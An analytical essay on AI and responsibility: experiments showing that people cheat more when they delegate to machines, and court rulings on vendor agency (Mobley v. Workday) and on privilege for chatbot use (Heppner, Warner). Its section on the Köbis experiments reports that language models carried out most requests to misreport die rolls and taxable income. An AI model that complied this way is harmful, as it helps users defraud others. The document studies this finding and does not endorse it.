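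In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 597 Americans to report the die rolls themselves or have a machine report for them. Those who used the machine instructed it in one of three ways. Some wrote rules for which number it should report for each face of the die. Others chose whether it would learn from a set of example reports that were honest, somewhat inflated or all sixes. A third group only set a goal by turning a dial with seven settings from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

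| How the rolls were reported | What a participant had to do in order to cheat | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| By the participant | Enter a false number | About 95% |
| By a machine following explicit rules | State a false number for at least one face of the die | About 75% |
| By a machine learning from examples | Choose a set of examples with inflated reports | About 50% |
| By a machine given only a goal | Turn the dial away from accuracy | About 15% |

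Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to people's reluctance to see themselves as dishonest. Someone who writes "if the roll is 3, report 6" has plainly ordered a lie, but someone who turns a dial toward profit can leave the machine to work out how to make more money without ever mentioning lying. Similarly, a lawyer who enters three hours on a timesheet for two hours of work is obviously lying. If the lawyer instead asks an AI agent to "make sure we capture all the billable time", the agent might produce the same entry without the lawyer ever having to think of it as a lie.

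Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so a participant who turned it at random would have been honest about 14% of the time, close to the 15% observed. A dial also encourages people to choose a middle setting. But the main findings held when the researchers compared the size of the reported numbers instead of counting honest participants, and when they changed the dial's labels. The experiment is therefore good evidence that vague instructions increase cheating, although the share of people who would knowingly lie through a machine may be well below 85%.

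The researchers had not expected the result for explicit rules to differ so much from the result for personal reporting, since participants have to spell out the lie in both cases. A machine that follows explicit rules is as clearly an instrument as find-and-replace, yet the share of people who were honest was around 20 percentage points lower when they used one. Using even a plain instrument can therefore change how honestly people behave.

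A second experiment, with 801 people, let those in the machine groups choose whether to delegate. About half did, whichever form of instruction they were offered, and those who delegated were about as dishonest as the participants in the first experiment. Being forced to use a machine therefore does not explain the cheating. But people who choose to delegate may differ from those who do not, so the first experiment is better evidence of cause and effect.

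Neither experiment used a language model. Köbis and colleagues explain that simple algorithms did the reporting. The one behind the dial picked numbers at random from the list and raised or lowered them until the total matched the chosen setting. Older office software can work similarly. Excel's Goal Seek, for instance, changes an input until a formula reaches the user's target, and an accountant could use it to find the estimate that produces a desired profit. The results depended on how people gave instructions, so they do not distinguish generative AI from earlier software.

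In a third set of experiments, which did involve language models, the researchers asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary English, once for a human agent and once for a machine. Participants judged that about 25% of their own instructions asked for some cheating, roughly the same share as with explicit rules. Independent readers put the share at 40%. The researchers found no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans. Typing a request to a chatbot thus had a much smaller effect than turning the dial, perhaps because people still had to put what they wanted into words.

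Human agents followed about 40% of instructions to cheat fully, even though obeying earned them money, while language models followed about 95%. The difference remained when the researchers gave machines the instructions written for humans, and vice versa.

The researchers then repeated the comparison with a task closer to ordinary life. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and had to declare their earnings, which were subject to a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. This time people asked for slightly more cheating from machines. On average, they intended machines to declare 82.9% of the income and human agents to declare 85.0%. Models carried out about 60% of the requests to declare nothing, while humans carried out about 25%.

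The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all long outdated by late 2026, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current products. Warnings in the models' instructions reduced cheating. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's message, worked best, while a general reminder about fairness and integrity was less effective. But a company that sells a general-purpose agent cannot write a ban for every form of dishonesty in every profession.

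A word processor never refuses to type a false timesheet. In this respect, the language models behaved more like instruments than like human agents. But users could instruct them as they would an assistant, without working out the steps. A junior lawyer who receives a vague request to improve the billing figures may ask what the partner means, or refuse. Software that accepts the request and does whatever achieves the goal removes that check. This combination of compliance and vague instruction is a better reason than the dial experiment alone to treat AI agents differently from word processors.

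Cheating could be less common in professional work than in the experiments. A lawyer who falsifies a bill risks losing a license, and a written prompt may leave more evidence than a conversation with a colleague. People may also be less keen to delegate than vendors hope. In both the die-roll and the tax experiments with language models, 74% of participants said they would rather do the task themselves in future. An employer can respect that preference by letting staff decline to delegate, and can also choose software that requires them to state what they want done.

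### Calling the software a tool or a teammate

Vendors describe similar products as tools, assistants, collaborators and agents, and these labels may affect how people behave. To test this directly, researchers could give two groups the same system, describe it as a tool to one and a teammate to the other, and compare how much people trusted it and whom they blamed for mistakes.

*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) varied whether a teammate in a group game was labeled human or AI. Participants' contributions depended on what the group as a whole did, not on the label. Those whose teammate was labeled AI felt slightly less pressure to go along with the others, but both sets of participants had similar views of fairness and trust. Participants described the AI as trustworthy and part of the team, but saw its role as more like a tool's. Most said they would not blame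 it for a failure.

These answers suggest that people find "tool" and "teammate" less incompatible than philosophers do. They do not show whom people would blame instead of the AI, which might be another player, the company that made the AI, or nobody. The game also gave players only anonymous group totals, so they could not see what the AI had contributed. A label might matter more or less when a partner reads a brief by an AI agent and can see exactly what it wrote.

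Questions about trust should also specify who or what people are trusting. *Same Team Label, Different Evidence* (2026), an audit of research on teams of people and AI, distinguishes trust in the AI, between human colleagues, in the mixed team and in the organization that uses the AI. A lawyer may trust the firm to have chosen its software carefully but distrust every citation the software produces. If the firm starts calling the software a "teammate" and a survey then shows more trust, the firm still needs to know whether its lawyers have become more confident in their colleagues or have stopped looking up the cases the software cites.

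## When the law treats software as acting for someone

A law firm can call its software a "teammate" without changing anyone's legal position, but in law an "agent" is someone who acts for another party, the principal. This relationship helps determine who is liable when something goes wrong. Job applicants have sued the maker of a screening program, arguing that the company became the legal agent of the employers who bought its software. Other courts have had to decide whose act it is when a chatbot misinforms a customer or an AI agent shops on a website.

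### The four elements of legal agency

American courts often take their definition from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a 2006 summary of judge-made law by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, finds four elements in it:

1. The principal shows that it agrees to have the agent act for it.
2. The agent acts on the principal's behalf.
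3. The agent is subject to the principal's control.
4. The agent shows that it agrees too, or performs the service the principal asked for.

A junior lawyer who drafts a brief for a partner meets all four requirements. The Restatement reserves the role of agent for persons, so a chatbot that drafts the same brief is not an agent, even though it seems to meet the requirements by working for the partner, stopping on command and performing the service. A comment to section 1.04 describes computer programs as instrumentalities of the people who use them. On this view, a program remains an instrument however many choices it makes. The company that supplies the program is a legal person, though, and can be an agent.

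### Mobley's allegations against Workday

Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He holds a finance degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college, and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's recruiting software, and that all of them turned him down. One of the jobs was at Hewlett Packard, where he was already a contractor in a role with much the same requirements. He applied for another, at the insurer Unum, at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected within the hour.

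In February 2023 Mobley sued Workday but none of the employers. He relied mainly on three federal laws that prohibit employment discrimination based on race, age and disability. He alleged that Workday's software learned from biased data and copied employers' existing preferences, and that applicants had to get past it to reach an interview. He also alleged that personality tests in the application process disadvantaged people with depression and anxiety.

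Workday replied that it sells software and that these laws do not cover software vendors. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the complaint in January 2024 but let Mobley amend it. Her ruling on the amended version, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024), is the most detailed so far on when a software company acts as its customers' legal agent.

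### What Judge Lin decided in July 2024

The three laws apply to employers, and each defines "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Legal agency ordinarily makes a principal liable for its agent's actions, but these laws also make the agent directly liable.

Judge Lin held that a company can be an employer's agent if the employer has delegated to it a function that employers traditionally perform, such as deciding whom to reject and whom to interview. Workday's website advertised that the software could save time by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward", and a rejection email sent in the middle of the night suggested that no person had made the decision. If Mobley's account was true, she reasoned, the software was "not simply implementing in a rote way the criteria that employers set forth" but taking part in the decision.

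She then explained which software vendors would not be agents. If an employer used a spreadsheet to sort workers by date of birth and exclude everyone over forty, that would be discrimination, but the spreadsheet's maker would not be the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet does not help determine whom to hire. Similarly, an email provider does not become an agent when an employer uses its service to send rejections.

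This contrast applies whether or not the software uses AI. Judge Lin found nothing in the laws or the earlier cases that distinguished delegating a function to a machine from delegating it to a person. She cited *Spirt*, a 1982 case about a company that administered retirement benefits for an employer. The company calculated the benefits using mortality tables that led to higher payments for men, and an appeals court held it liable as an agent without considering how it did the calculations. Judge Lin wrote that, under Workday's argument, the company could have escaped liability by selling the employer an automated system that did the same calculations.

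Judge Lin's other main reason was a gap in responsibility. At the hearing she asked Workday's lawyer to imagine a vendor that secretly designs its software to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. The lawyer acknowledged that an employer would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the employer did not know and the vendor could not be liable as an agent, nobody would be liable. Matthias's responsibility gap arose because nobody could predict what a machine would do, but the vendor in Judge Lin's example knows what its software does. The gap there would come from how a court read the word "agent".

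Workday also argued at the hearing that the phrase "any agent" makes employers liable for their agents but does not make the agents themselves liable. It cited *Miller*, a 1993 appeals ruling that individual supervisors are not personally liable under these laws. Judge Lin thought Workday had raised the argument too late, but she also rejected it on the merits. *Miller* protected individual employees with limited resources, whom an employer can easily discipline. Workday is a large company, and Mobley did not allege that its customers kept it under tight control.

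The court concluded that Mobley had adequately alleged that Workday, the company, is an agent of its customers. The opinion sometimes refers to an "automated agent" and to "software decisionmakers", which could be misread as a ruling that a program can be a legal agent. The program's actions are evidence of what those customers delegated to Workday.

Judge Lin rejected Mobley's theory that Workday is an employment agency, because such agencies find candidates for employers and Mobley had found the jobs himself. She also dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination. The surviving claims allege disparate impact, meaning that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group even if nobody intended it to. Because Workday had asked her to dismiss the case before any evidence was in, she had to assume that Mobley's factual allegations were true.

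### Who controls the software?

Judge Lin asked what function employers had delegated to Workday, and her reasoning does not fit easily with the Restatement's requirement of control. An employer cannot inspect Workday's decision rules or watch them operate. She treated the lack of tight control as a reason to hold Workday liable, but under the Restatement a party that nobody controls is not an agent.

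Chang tries to reconcile the two. The Restatement's comments allow a person to be an agent even if the principal has no right to control the agent's professional judgment, and a principal keeps its right of control even if it never uses it. Workday's customers can cancel the contract, switch features off, audit the results and override individual decisions. Chang concludes that the customers keep control in the legal sense and have delegated only the moment-to-moment screening.

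The comparison with a professional is persuasive, since a lawyer is the client's agent even though the client does not tell the lawyer how to construct an argument. But the powers on Chang's list are too common to distinguish agents from tools. A law firm can also cancel its subscription to a word processor, switch off autocorrect and override a suggested spelling. If those powers are enough control for agency, almost every software vendor meets the control requirement, and another test is needed to distinguish Workday from the maker of a spreadsheet.

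Chang's larger aim is to show that the agency theory can survive a change in federal policy. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces these laws, filed a brief supporting Mobley in April 2024. In January 2025 it withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring, and that April an executive order directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. The Supreme Court had meanwhile ended deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws. Chang replies that the theory has always depended on the word "agent" in the laws themselves, not on the Commission's reading. The Supreme Court held in 1992 that undefined terms of this kind normally keep their common-law meaning.

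### Decisional weight

Chang distinguishes Workday from a spreadsheet maker by decisional weight, meaning how far a system's output settles a decision in practice, even if a person is formally free to decide otherwise. If software rejects applicants automatically and no recruiter sees them, the employer has clearly delegated the decision, and the vendor is the employer's agent. If a vendor supplies a searchable database of candidates without scoring or filtering them, the output does not settle any decision, so the vendor has clearly provided only a tool.

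Software that makes recommendations is harder to classify. HiredScore, which Workday bought in 2024, produces recommendations that recruiters then review. For Chang, whether the vendor is an agent depends on how recruiters use them. The vendor is not an agent if recruiters treat a recommendation as one consideration among several. It is an agent if they can overrule recommendations but almost never do, because a recommendation against an applicant then has the same weight as an automatic rejection. Applicants cannot see how an employer reaches its decisions, so Chang suggests that they look for indirect evidence, such as a vendor's claim to cut screening time by a stated percentage, or statistics showing that nobody below a certain score gets an interview.

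Rare overrides are weaker evidence than Chang implies. An employer that interviews 20 of 1,000 applicants will turn down nearly everyone with a low score, even if its recruiters read every application with care and ignore the score. Recruiters may also agree with the software because it is right. A better test would show recruiters the same applications with different scores:

decisional weight = share interviewed with a high score − share interviewed with a low score

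Suppose recruiters interview 30% of a set of applicants when the software labels them "strong", and 3% of the same applicants when it labels them "low". The label changes the outcome for 27 in every 100, so the recruiters' formal freedom to disagree with it means little. If the figures were 12% and 10%, the recruiters would be making nearly all the decisions themselves. An employer could run this experiment fairly cheaply, but rejected applicants, who have to prove the label's effect in court, could not.

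Decisional weight also depends on the customer. Two employers can buy the same product, and one may follow its scores while the other ignores them. The vendor would then be an agent of the first but not the second, even though it may not know how either uses the software.

Vendors will object that such liability would cripple the software industry. Chang answers that staffing agencies and outside recruiters have faced it for decades, and that vendors and employers can settle by contract which of them ultimately pays. Another advantage is that the test depends on how the software is used in practice, so a vendor could not avoid liability by adding an "approve" button if recruiters press it all day without reading.

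### Where Walters v. OpenAI fits

Chang uses a defamation case, *Walters v. OpenAI*, to show where a vendor's liability as an agent ends. A journalist got false statements from ChatGPT and recognized within about an hour and a half that they were false. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. On Chang's reading, OpenAI had not taken over any function that the journalist traditionally performed. The journalist chose the prompt, read the output and judged it, and so remained the decision-maker. The court was ruling on defamation, so its decision offers at most indirect support for a theory of agency.

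By the same reasoning, a lawyer who prompts a chatbot for a brief, reads the draft and decides whether to file it remains the decision-maker. Chang holds the lawyer responsible for false material in a filing, not the tool that generated it. The reasoning fits less well when a lawyer files drafts unread. In practice, the software's output then determines what the court receives, much as a score determines an applicant's outcome when recruiters look at nothing else. The lawyer would still be responsible, but it would be hard to argue that the software had no weight in the decision.

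Chang would not extend agency to developers who publish a model for anyone to download. An employer that installs such a model and screens applicants with it has no agreement with the developer, so the developer has not consented to act for anyone. Applicants who sued Eightfold AI, another hiring-software company, in January 2026 relied on consumer-reporting laws rather than the agency theory. Chang connects this choice to Eightfold's product, which recommends candidates to a recruiter and does not reject anyone automatically.

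### Workday's reply

Workday disputes both the theory and the facts. In a 2025 brief, it compared its recruiting product to Microsoft Word because every customer buys the same off-the-shelf software and decides how to use it. Customers can enable, disable or ignore its features, including the AI ones. They can review every application individually, and Workday says it stresses to them the importance of human decisions. It also says it cannot see its customers' job postings or their applicants' data.

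The brief also offers an explanation for the midnight emails. A customer can set the software to immediately send a rejection to anyone who says they are unwilling to relocate. No AI is involved, and the customer chose the rule. In *Mobley v. Workday*, See and Tyman (2024), employment lawyers at a firm that advises companies, had already pointed out that a rejection within the hour might only reflect an employer's own minimum requirements. They also doubted that most employers would describe themselves as delegating decisions to the software.

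If that is what happened to Mobley, Workday should win on those rejections even under Judge Lin's test. A rule that excludes everyone who will not relocate works like the spreadsheet filter in her example, since the employer sets the criterion and the software applies it. A fast rejection shows that the process was automatic, but not who decided to exclude the applicant.

The comparison with Word is less convincing for features that evaluate people. Workday's Candidate Skills Match extracts skills from a job posting and an application and compares them. According to the court's May 2025 order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, it reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". A traditional word processor does not evaluate applicants. Word now contains Copilot, however, and a recruiter could presumably ask it to pick the best five of fifty résumés. If the recruiter then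 deleted the other forty-five unread, an ordinary office program would have influenced the decision as much as a specialized screening tool. It is an open question whether that would make Microsoft the employer's agent. The employer would have a contract with Microsoft, but Microsoft might fairly say that it never agreed to screen anyone.

### California's 2025 regulation

California has adopted a similar theory in its employment regulations. Chang reports that, since October 2025, any person who directly or indirectly performs one of an employer's traditional functions on its behalf has counted as the employer's agent. The definition expressly covers cases in which an automated system carries out all or part of the activity or decision. As under the Restatement, the agent is a person, which in law normally includes a company, and the automated system is the means by which that person acts.

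The regulation goes further than Chang's test in that the words "in part" could cover a vendor whose scores have only a small influence on a decision. The definition sets no minimum for that influence. A court would still have to decide when a vendor selling a scoring feature is exercising the employer's function and when it is merely supplying information.

The agreement between Judge Lin, the California regulators and Mobley's lawyers shows that her ruling has been influential, but it is not the strong evidence for the theory that Chang takes it to be. Chang calls them three independent drafters, but the regulators finished their text after the ruling, in language that Chang says closely tracks it, and the lawyers had every reason to word their latest complaint to fit a decision they had won. Higher courts will have to settle whether the ruling is correct.

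### The case in late 2026

In May 2025 Judge Lin gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed as a collective action, a group lawsuit that people must opt into. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) described the standard as a "low bar", and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explained that courts apply a stricter one after the two sides exchange evidence. Workday disclosed that its software had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period, which Chang says could make this the largest collective ever certified. In July 2025 Judge Lin added two HiredScore features to the case, rejecting Workday's argument that HiredScore was a separate product.

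The plaintiffs have continued to win most of the preliminary rulings. In June 2026 Judge Lin let them sue under California law for jobs outside the state, because Workday had allegedly acted from its California headquarters. She also kept alive a claim that the software rejects people on signs of disability such as gaps in their employment history (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). Workday responded that its tools do not make hiring decisions "in California or anywhere else". In July the judge refused to let Workday appeal on the age claim before the case ends, reasoning that an early appeal would not end the case any sooner (Mealey's, *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit*, 2026).

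On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the age-discrimination collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes the filings, in which Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday argues there is no evidence that its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened most of the people who joined. Of the employers the plaintiffs named in their declarations, 112 had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 had not, yet applicants reported the same rejection or silence from both groups.

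That last argument is effective against anyone who infers from a rejection that AI was responsible. But it does not show that the AI features made no difference, because rejection and silence are the usual results of job applications with or without them. A proper test would compare the rejection rates of older and younger applicants with the features on and off. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age because the data the plaintiffs obtained does not include it. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that a judge held in June that attorney-client privilege protects the data from Workday's own bias tests, so the plaintiffs cannot use that either.

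Workday also argues that a court could only judge agency job by job, because recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject. This is the weakness of decisional weight for the plaintiffs, because if a vendor is an agent only where recruiters defer to its scores, thousands of applicants may each have to show how a particular recruiter behaved. Judge Lin has so far avoided the problem in her orders by defining the group by what the software did, which was to score, sort, rank or screen applicants. She is due to hear both requests on March 9, 2027.

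Judge Lin has held that Workday would be an agent if Mobley's allegations were true. No court has yet found that Workday's AI rejected Mobley or anyone else, that it disadvantages older, Black or disabled applicants, or that any employer delegated its decisions to Workday.

### Chatbots, contracts and shopping agents

Companies have also tried to avoid responsibility for their own software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a passenger relied on wrong information about bereavement fares from the chatbot on the airline's website. The airline suggested that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him. A Canadian tribunal treated this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and rejected it. The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for all the information there, whether it came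 from a fixed page or a chatbot. The tribunal did not need the law of agency to reach this result, because a customer dealing with a company's website is dealing with the company.

American electronic-transactions law uses the term "electronic agent" for a program or other automated means that someone uses to start or respond to a transaction without a person reviewing each step. Two electronic agents can make a binding contract even if nobody at either company knows about it at the time. Despite the name, an electronic agent is not a legal agent in the Restatement's sense. It doesn't have to consent to anything, it owes nobody any duties, and its actions count as those of the person using it. The term covers simple ordering systems that predate language models by decades, so it doesn't indicate how much a program decides.

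Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, an assistant that buys things on Amazon for its users. In March 2026 Amazon obtained an order that temporarily kept Perplexity's shopping tools off its site, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, overturned it on August 4. Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot* reported that the court thought Amazon unlikely to prove that the tool had "accessed" its servers in violation of computer-hacking laws. According to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), the ruling treats the user, not Perplexity, as accessing the site through the agent. Amazon asked the court to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place in September, MediaPost reported in *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

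For this purpose, the court treated an AI agent much like a web browser, even though Comet's assistant carries out the purchase. The court was ruling on a temporary order, so it predicted how Amazon's claim would turn out and did not finally decide it. The ruling is also about access under hacking laws, so it would not settle whether the customer, Perplexity or Amazon had to bear the cost if an assistant bought forty lamps for someone who wanted four.

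The courts in *Mobley* and *Amazon v. Perplexity* were interpreting different words, though their decisions appear to conflict. In *Mobley*, where the vendor may be liable for what its software does for customers, Judge Lin had to decide who counts as "any agent" of an employer. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, where the vendor probably is not liable, the appeals court had to decide who "accesses" a computer.

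### Which test each authority applies

| Authority | What the answer depends on | Whose act or responsibility it is | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement of Agency | Assent, acting on another's behalf, and control | The user's, if only a program is involved | Influential summary, not binding |
| *Mobley v. Workday* | Whether employers delegated a traditional hiring function | The vendor's as well as the employer's | Rests on allegations |
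| Chang | How far the output settles the decision in practice | The vendor's too, if the weight is high | A scholar's proposal |
| California's regulation | Whether someone exercises an employer's function on its behalf | That person's or company's, even if it uses an automated system | Binding under California employment law |
| *Walters v. OpenAI* | Defamation law; for Chang, who judged the output | Not OpenAI's | Trial court ruling |
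| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | Whether the information was part of the company's website | The company's | Tribunal decision in one dispute |
| Electronic-transactions law | Whether someone used the program to transact | That person's or company's | Statute |
| *Amazon v. Perplexity* | Who "accesses" the site under hacking laws | The user's | Preliminary ruling |

None of these authorities makes a program itself liable. They differ on which people or companies are responsible for it, and under several, its sophistication does not matter. A lawyer whose AI agent files a brief with an invented case could not use *Mobley* to shift the blame to the vendor. Judge Lin relied on laws that extend an employer's duties to "any agent", and even those laws do not release an employer that delegates to an agent. The lawyer's duty to the court would remain even if the vendor were the lawyer's legal agent.

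## Whether using a chatbot counts as telling someone

In an American lawsuit, each side usually has to hand over relevant documents when the other asks. Judges now have to decide whether that includes what people type into chatbots while preparing a case. The answer depends largely on whether using a chatbot is like writing in a word processor, which nobody thinks of as telling someone, or like confiding in an outsider.

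### Two protections and how people lose them

Attorney-client privilege lets people withhold communications between a client and a lawyer that are kept confidential and made to get or give legal advice. A client who forwards a lawyer's email to a friend usually loses the privilege, because the email is no longer confidential.

Work-product protection covers material that people prepare for a lawsuit they are in or expect, such as notes on the weak points of their case. A judge can still order them to hand it over if the opponent has a substantial need for it, but is much less likely to do so if it reveals a lawyer's opinions. People forfeit the protection if they show the material to the opponent or share it in a way that makes the opponent likely to get it, but not normally if they show it to a friend. So even if a chatbot counts as an outsider for the purposes of privilege, sharing material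 with it could leave work-product protection intact.

### Warner v. Gilbarco

Sohyon Warner represented herself in an employment discrimination suit against Gilbarco and used ChatGPT to help prepare her filings. Gilbarco demanded all documents and information about her use of AI tools in the case. In *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc* (Patti, 2026), the magistrate judge refused the demand, finding that it came too late, that it sought information of little or no relevance, and that work-product protection covered the material anyway.

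Gilbarco argued that Warner had waived work-product protection by using ChatGPT. Patti replied that only disclosure to an opponent, or in a way likely to reach one, would waive it, and that generative AI programs "are tools, not persons". He also agreed with Warner's brief that Gilbarco's theory "would nullify work-product protection in nearly every modern drafting environment". Midpage's *AI on Trial in New York* credits the brief's words to the court.

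### United States v. Heppner

Bradley Heppner, an executive, was charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning that he was a target of the investigation, he used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to prepare reports outlining his defense. His lawyers had not suggested this. FBI agents later seized about 31 documents recording the exchanges, and his lawyers argued that both protections applied. Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, held that neither did.

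Privilege did not cover Heppner's exchanges with Claude, because Claude is not a lawyer. The exchanges were also not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on users' inputs and to disclose data to third parties, including government regulators. Rakoff thought it was a closer question whether Heppner had been seeking legal advice, since Heppner meant to discuss the results with his lawyers. But sending them the documents afterward could not make the documents privileged. If he had typed in anything his lawyers had told him, he had waived privilege over that information.

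Rakoff rejected work-product protection for a different reason. He held that it exists to protect lawyers' thinking, and Heppner's lawyers had neither asked for the reports nor shaped them. Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco* points out that the result would have been the same if Heppner had written the reports by hand. The chatbot mattered more to the privilege claim, because Rakoff contrasted the exchanges with confidential notes a client writes for a lawyer.

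The two judges ruled on the same day, February 10, 2026. National Law Review dates *Warner* to February 17, but that is when Rakoff issued his written reasons.

### A draft saved to the cloud

A client who writes notes for a lawyer in an online word processor sends them to a company's servers, just as a client who types them into Claude does. Rakoff rejected this comparison. Using a word processor does not make anything privileged, he wrote, and if Claude is just software, a user cannot have the "trusting human relationship" with it that privilege requires. This is a good answer to the claim that talking to Claude creates a privilege. But the comparison also supports a more modest claim, that notes which would otherwise be privileged don't lose that status because they pass through a company's computers. Rakoff's answer to that claim has to rest mainly on Anthropic's terms.

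In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, Braswell (2026) took a more relaxed view of data collection. She observed that Google has access to millions of people's emails, yet courts in search-and-seizure cases have held that people can still reasonably expect their email to be private. She concluded that Archie Morgan, a self-represented plaintiff, could claim work-product protection for his use of AI even though the provider collected his data.

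She was stricter about the other side's secrets. Braswell barred both parties from entering confidential information into an AI system unless the provider's contract:

- prohibits it from storing or using inputs to train its model;
- prohibits it from disclosing them to anyone else, except where this is essential to the service;
- lets the user delete the information.

She acknowledged that this would exclude most free and cheap AI products and so disadvantage people without lawyers. The two parts of her ruling are consistent, because Morgan could take risks with his own notes but not with documents that V2X was required to give him.

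Other judges have distinguished between products. According to Charlotin's case tracker, a federal court in Kansas barred "open" AI tools for documents exchanged in a lawsuit but allowed "closed" ones. A British tribunal went further in 2025 and remarked that entering client letters into a tool such as ChatGPT puts them in the public domain and waives privilege. That seems overstated, since a company can store a letter without publishing it.

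Midpage, which sells AI software to lawyers, argues that courts have long asked who has access to what people put into a particular technology. A prisoner who knew that the phone line was recorded lost privilege over a call, while an employee who used private webmail on a company laptop kept privilege over the emails. The same test could explain some of the concern in *Heppner*. The government is the opponent in a criminal case, so terms that allow disclosure to the government make the opponent more likely to see the material.

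Rakoff wrote that if Heppner had used Claude on his lawyers' instructions, it might arguably have functioned like "a highly trained professional who may act as a lawyer's agent". He was referring to cases that extend privilege to outside experts, such as accountants, who help a lawyer advise a client. He did not decide the point, as the law firm Haynes Boone notes. A lawyer's instruction would help to show that the exchanges were part of the lawyer's work, but it would not change Anthropic's privacy policy, so the lawyer would still need to choose a product with suitable terms.

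In *Shealy v. Seaside Investments*, a Massachusetts dispute over the sale of a gas station, Earl Shealy forwarded a letter alleging default to his romantic partner, Debbi Fields, who had ChatGPT draft a reply (Nixon Peabody, 2026). She testified that she was merely "like a Xerox". In June 2026 the judge ordered Shealy to hand over the ChatGPT material because Fields had no role in the litigation and no lawyer had directed her.

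The judge in *Shealy* added that "AI is a tool, not a person", so nothing ChatGPT produces discloses the mental impressions of a lawyer or other representative. Patti had used almost the same words in *Warner* to reach the opposite result, reasoning that because ChatGPT is a tool, Warner had not told anybody anything by using it.

The Massachusetts judge's statement is too broad. If someone asks a chatbot how to explain a missed payment, both the question and the answer reveal what is worrying them. Inside Class Actions (2026) describes two California rulings that treated lawyers' prompts and the resulting outputs as work product.

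Rakoff described Heppner's use of Claude as communicating with it, which nobody says of typing in a word processor. Braswell drew the opposite conclusion from the conversational form of chatbots. She argued that chatbots simulate empathy and encourage people to confide in them, so users arguably have a stronger expectation of privacy than with email. She cited research finding that people disclose more to chatbots than to search engines.

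People's candor shows that they expect privacy, but not that the expectation is reasonable, especially if they have agreed to terms under which their chats aren't private. A chat history may give the provider more than a finished brief would, because it can include the author's doubts and failed arguments as well as the arguments the author kept. This makes the history more useful to an opponent, and also more like the private notes that work-product protection is meant to cover.

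### Do the two rulings conflict?

Many lawyers think *Warner* and *Heppner* are compatible. Warner was acting as her own lawyer in a civil case, while Heppner had lawyers but acted without them in a criminal one. Patti mainly considered whether Warner had waived work-product protection, whereas Rakoff found that Heppner's reports had never qualified for it. On this view, the judges applied established rules to different facts, and AI "neither confers protection nor automatically destroys it", as Arnold & Porter (2026) put it.

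Others find what the judges wrote harder to reconcile. Illinois Lawyer Now (2026) doubted that the difference in legal representation was enough to reconcile them. Patti treated ChatGPT as a tool, while Rakoff treated both Claude and Anthropic as outsiders to whom Heppner had passed information. Proskauer, another law firm, attributes the result in *Heppner* partly to the possibility that the tool's operator could see the exchanges.

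The compatibility view is right about the results. The judges described the software differently, but their descriptions are easier to reconcile than they seem, because Claude can be a tool even though Anthropic, a company, receives what people type into it. Patti acknowledged that such programs may have "administrators somewhere in the background" but attached no importance to them. Rakoff considered what the company was allowed to do with the text, which is a better way to decide whether a user has told someone something than asking whether the program is a tool.

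The judges in these cases do disagree on a separate question, whether people with lawyers get work-product protection for material they prepare on their own. The federal rule for civil cases covers documents prepared "by or for" a party, and Braswell found no support in its text for requiring a lawyer's involvement. The law firm McGuireWoods expressed surprise at Rakoff's decision to deny this protection in *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026). The dispute is about the rule's scope and would arise equally over a handwritten diary.

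### Rulings after February 2026

| Ruling | Who used the chatbot | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Morgan v. V2X* (Colorado, March) | Self-represented plaintiff | Protection available, but he had to name the AI platform he used with confidential material |
| *Tym v. Cerno* (New Mexico, April) | Self-represented plaintiff | Protection available, following *Morgan* |
| *Tate Group v. Legacy* (Texas, June 3) | Executive of a company in the lawsuit | Most of the material protected |
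| *Assini v. Hayward* (New York, June 4) | Self-represented defendant | Opponents could not get the records from OpenAI |
| *Shealy v. Seaside* (Massachusetts, June 16) | Partner of a plaintiff who had lawyers | Not protected |

In *Assini v Hayward*, the opponents subpoenaed OpenAI directly for John Recchio's prompts, uploads and outputs about the case. Fischer (2026) found Braswell's reasoning more persuasive than Rakoff's and quashed the subpoena. Unlike with notes on paper, a chatbot's provider may hold a copy that an opponent can try to obtain without going through the author.

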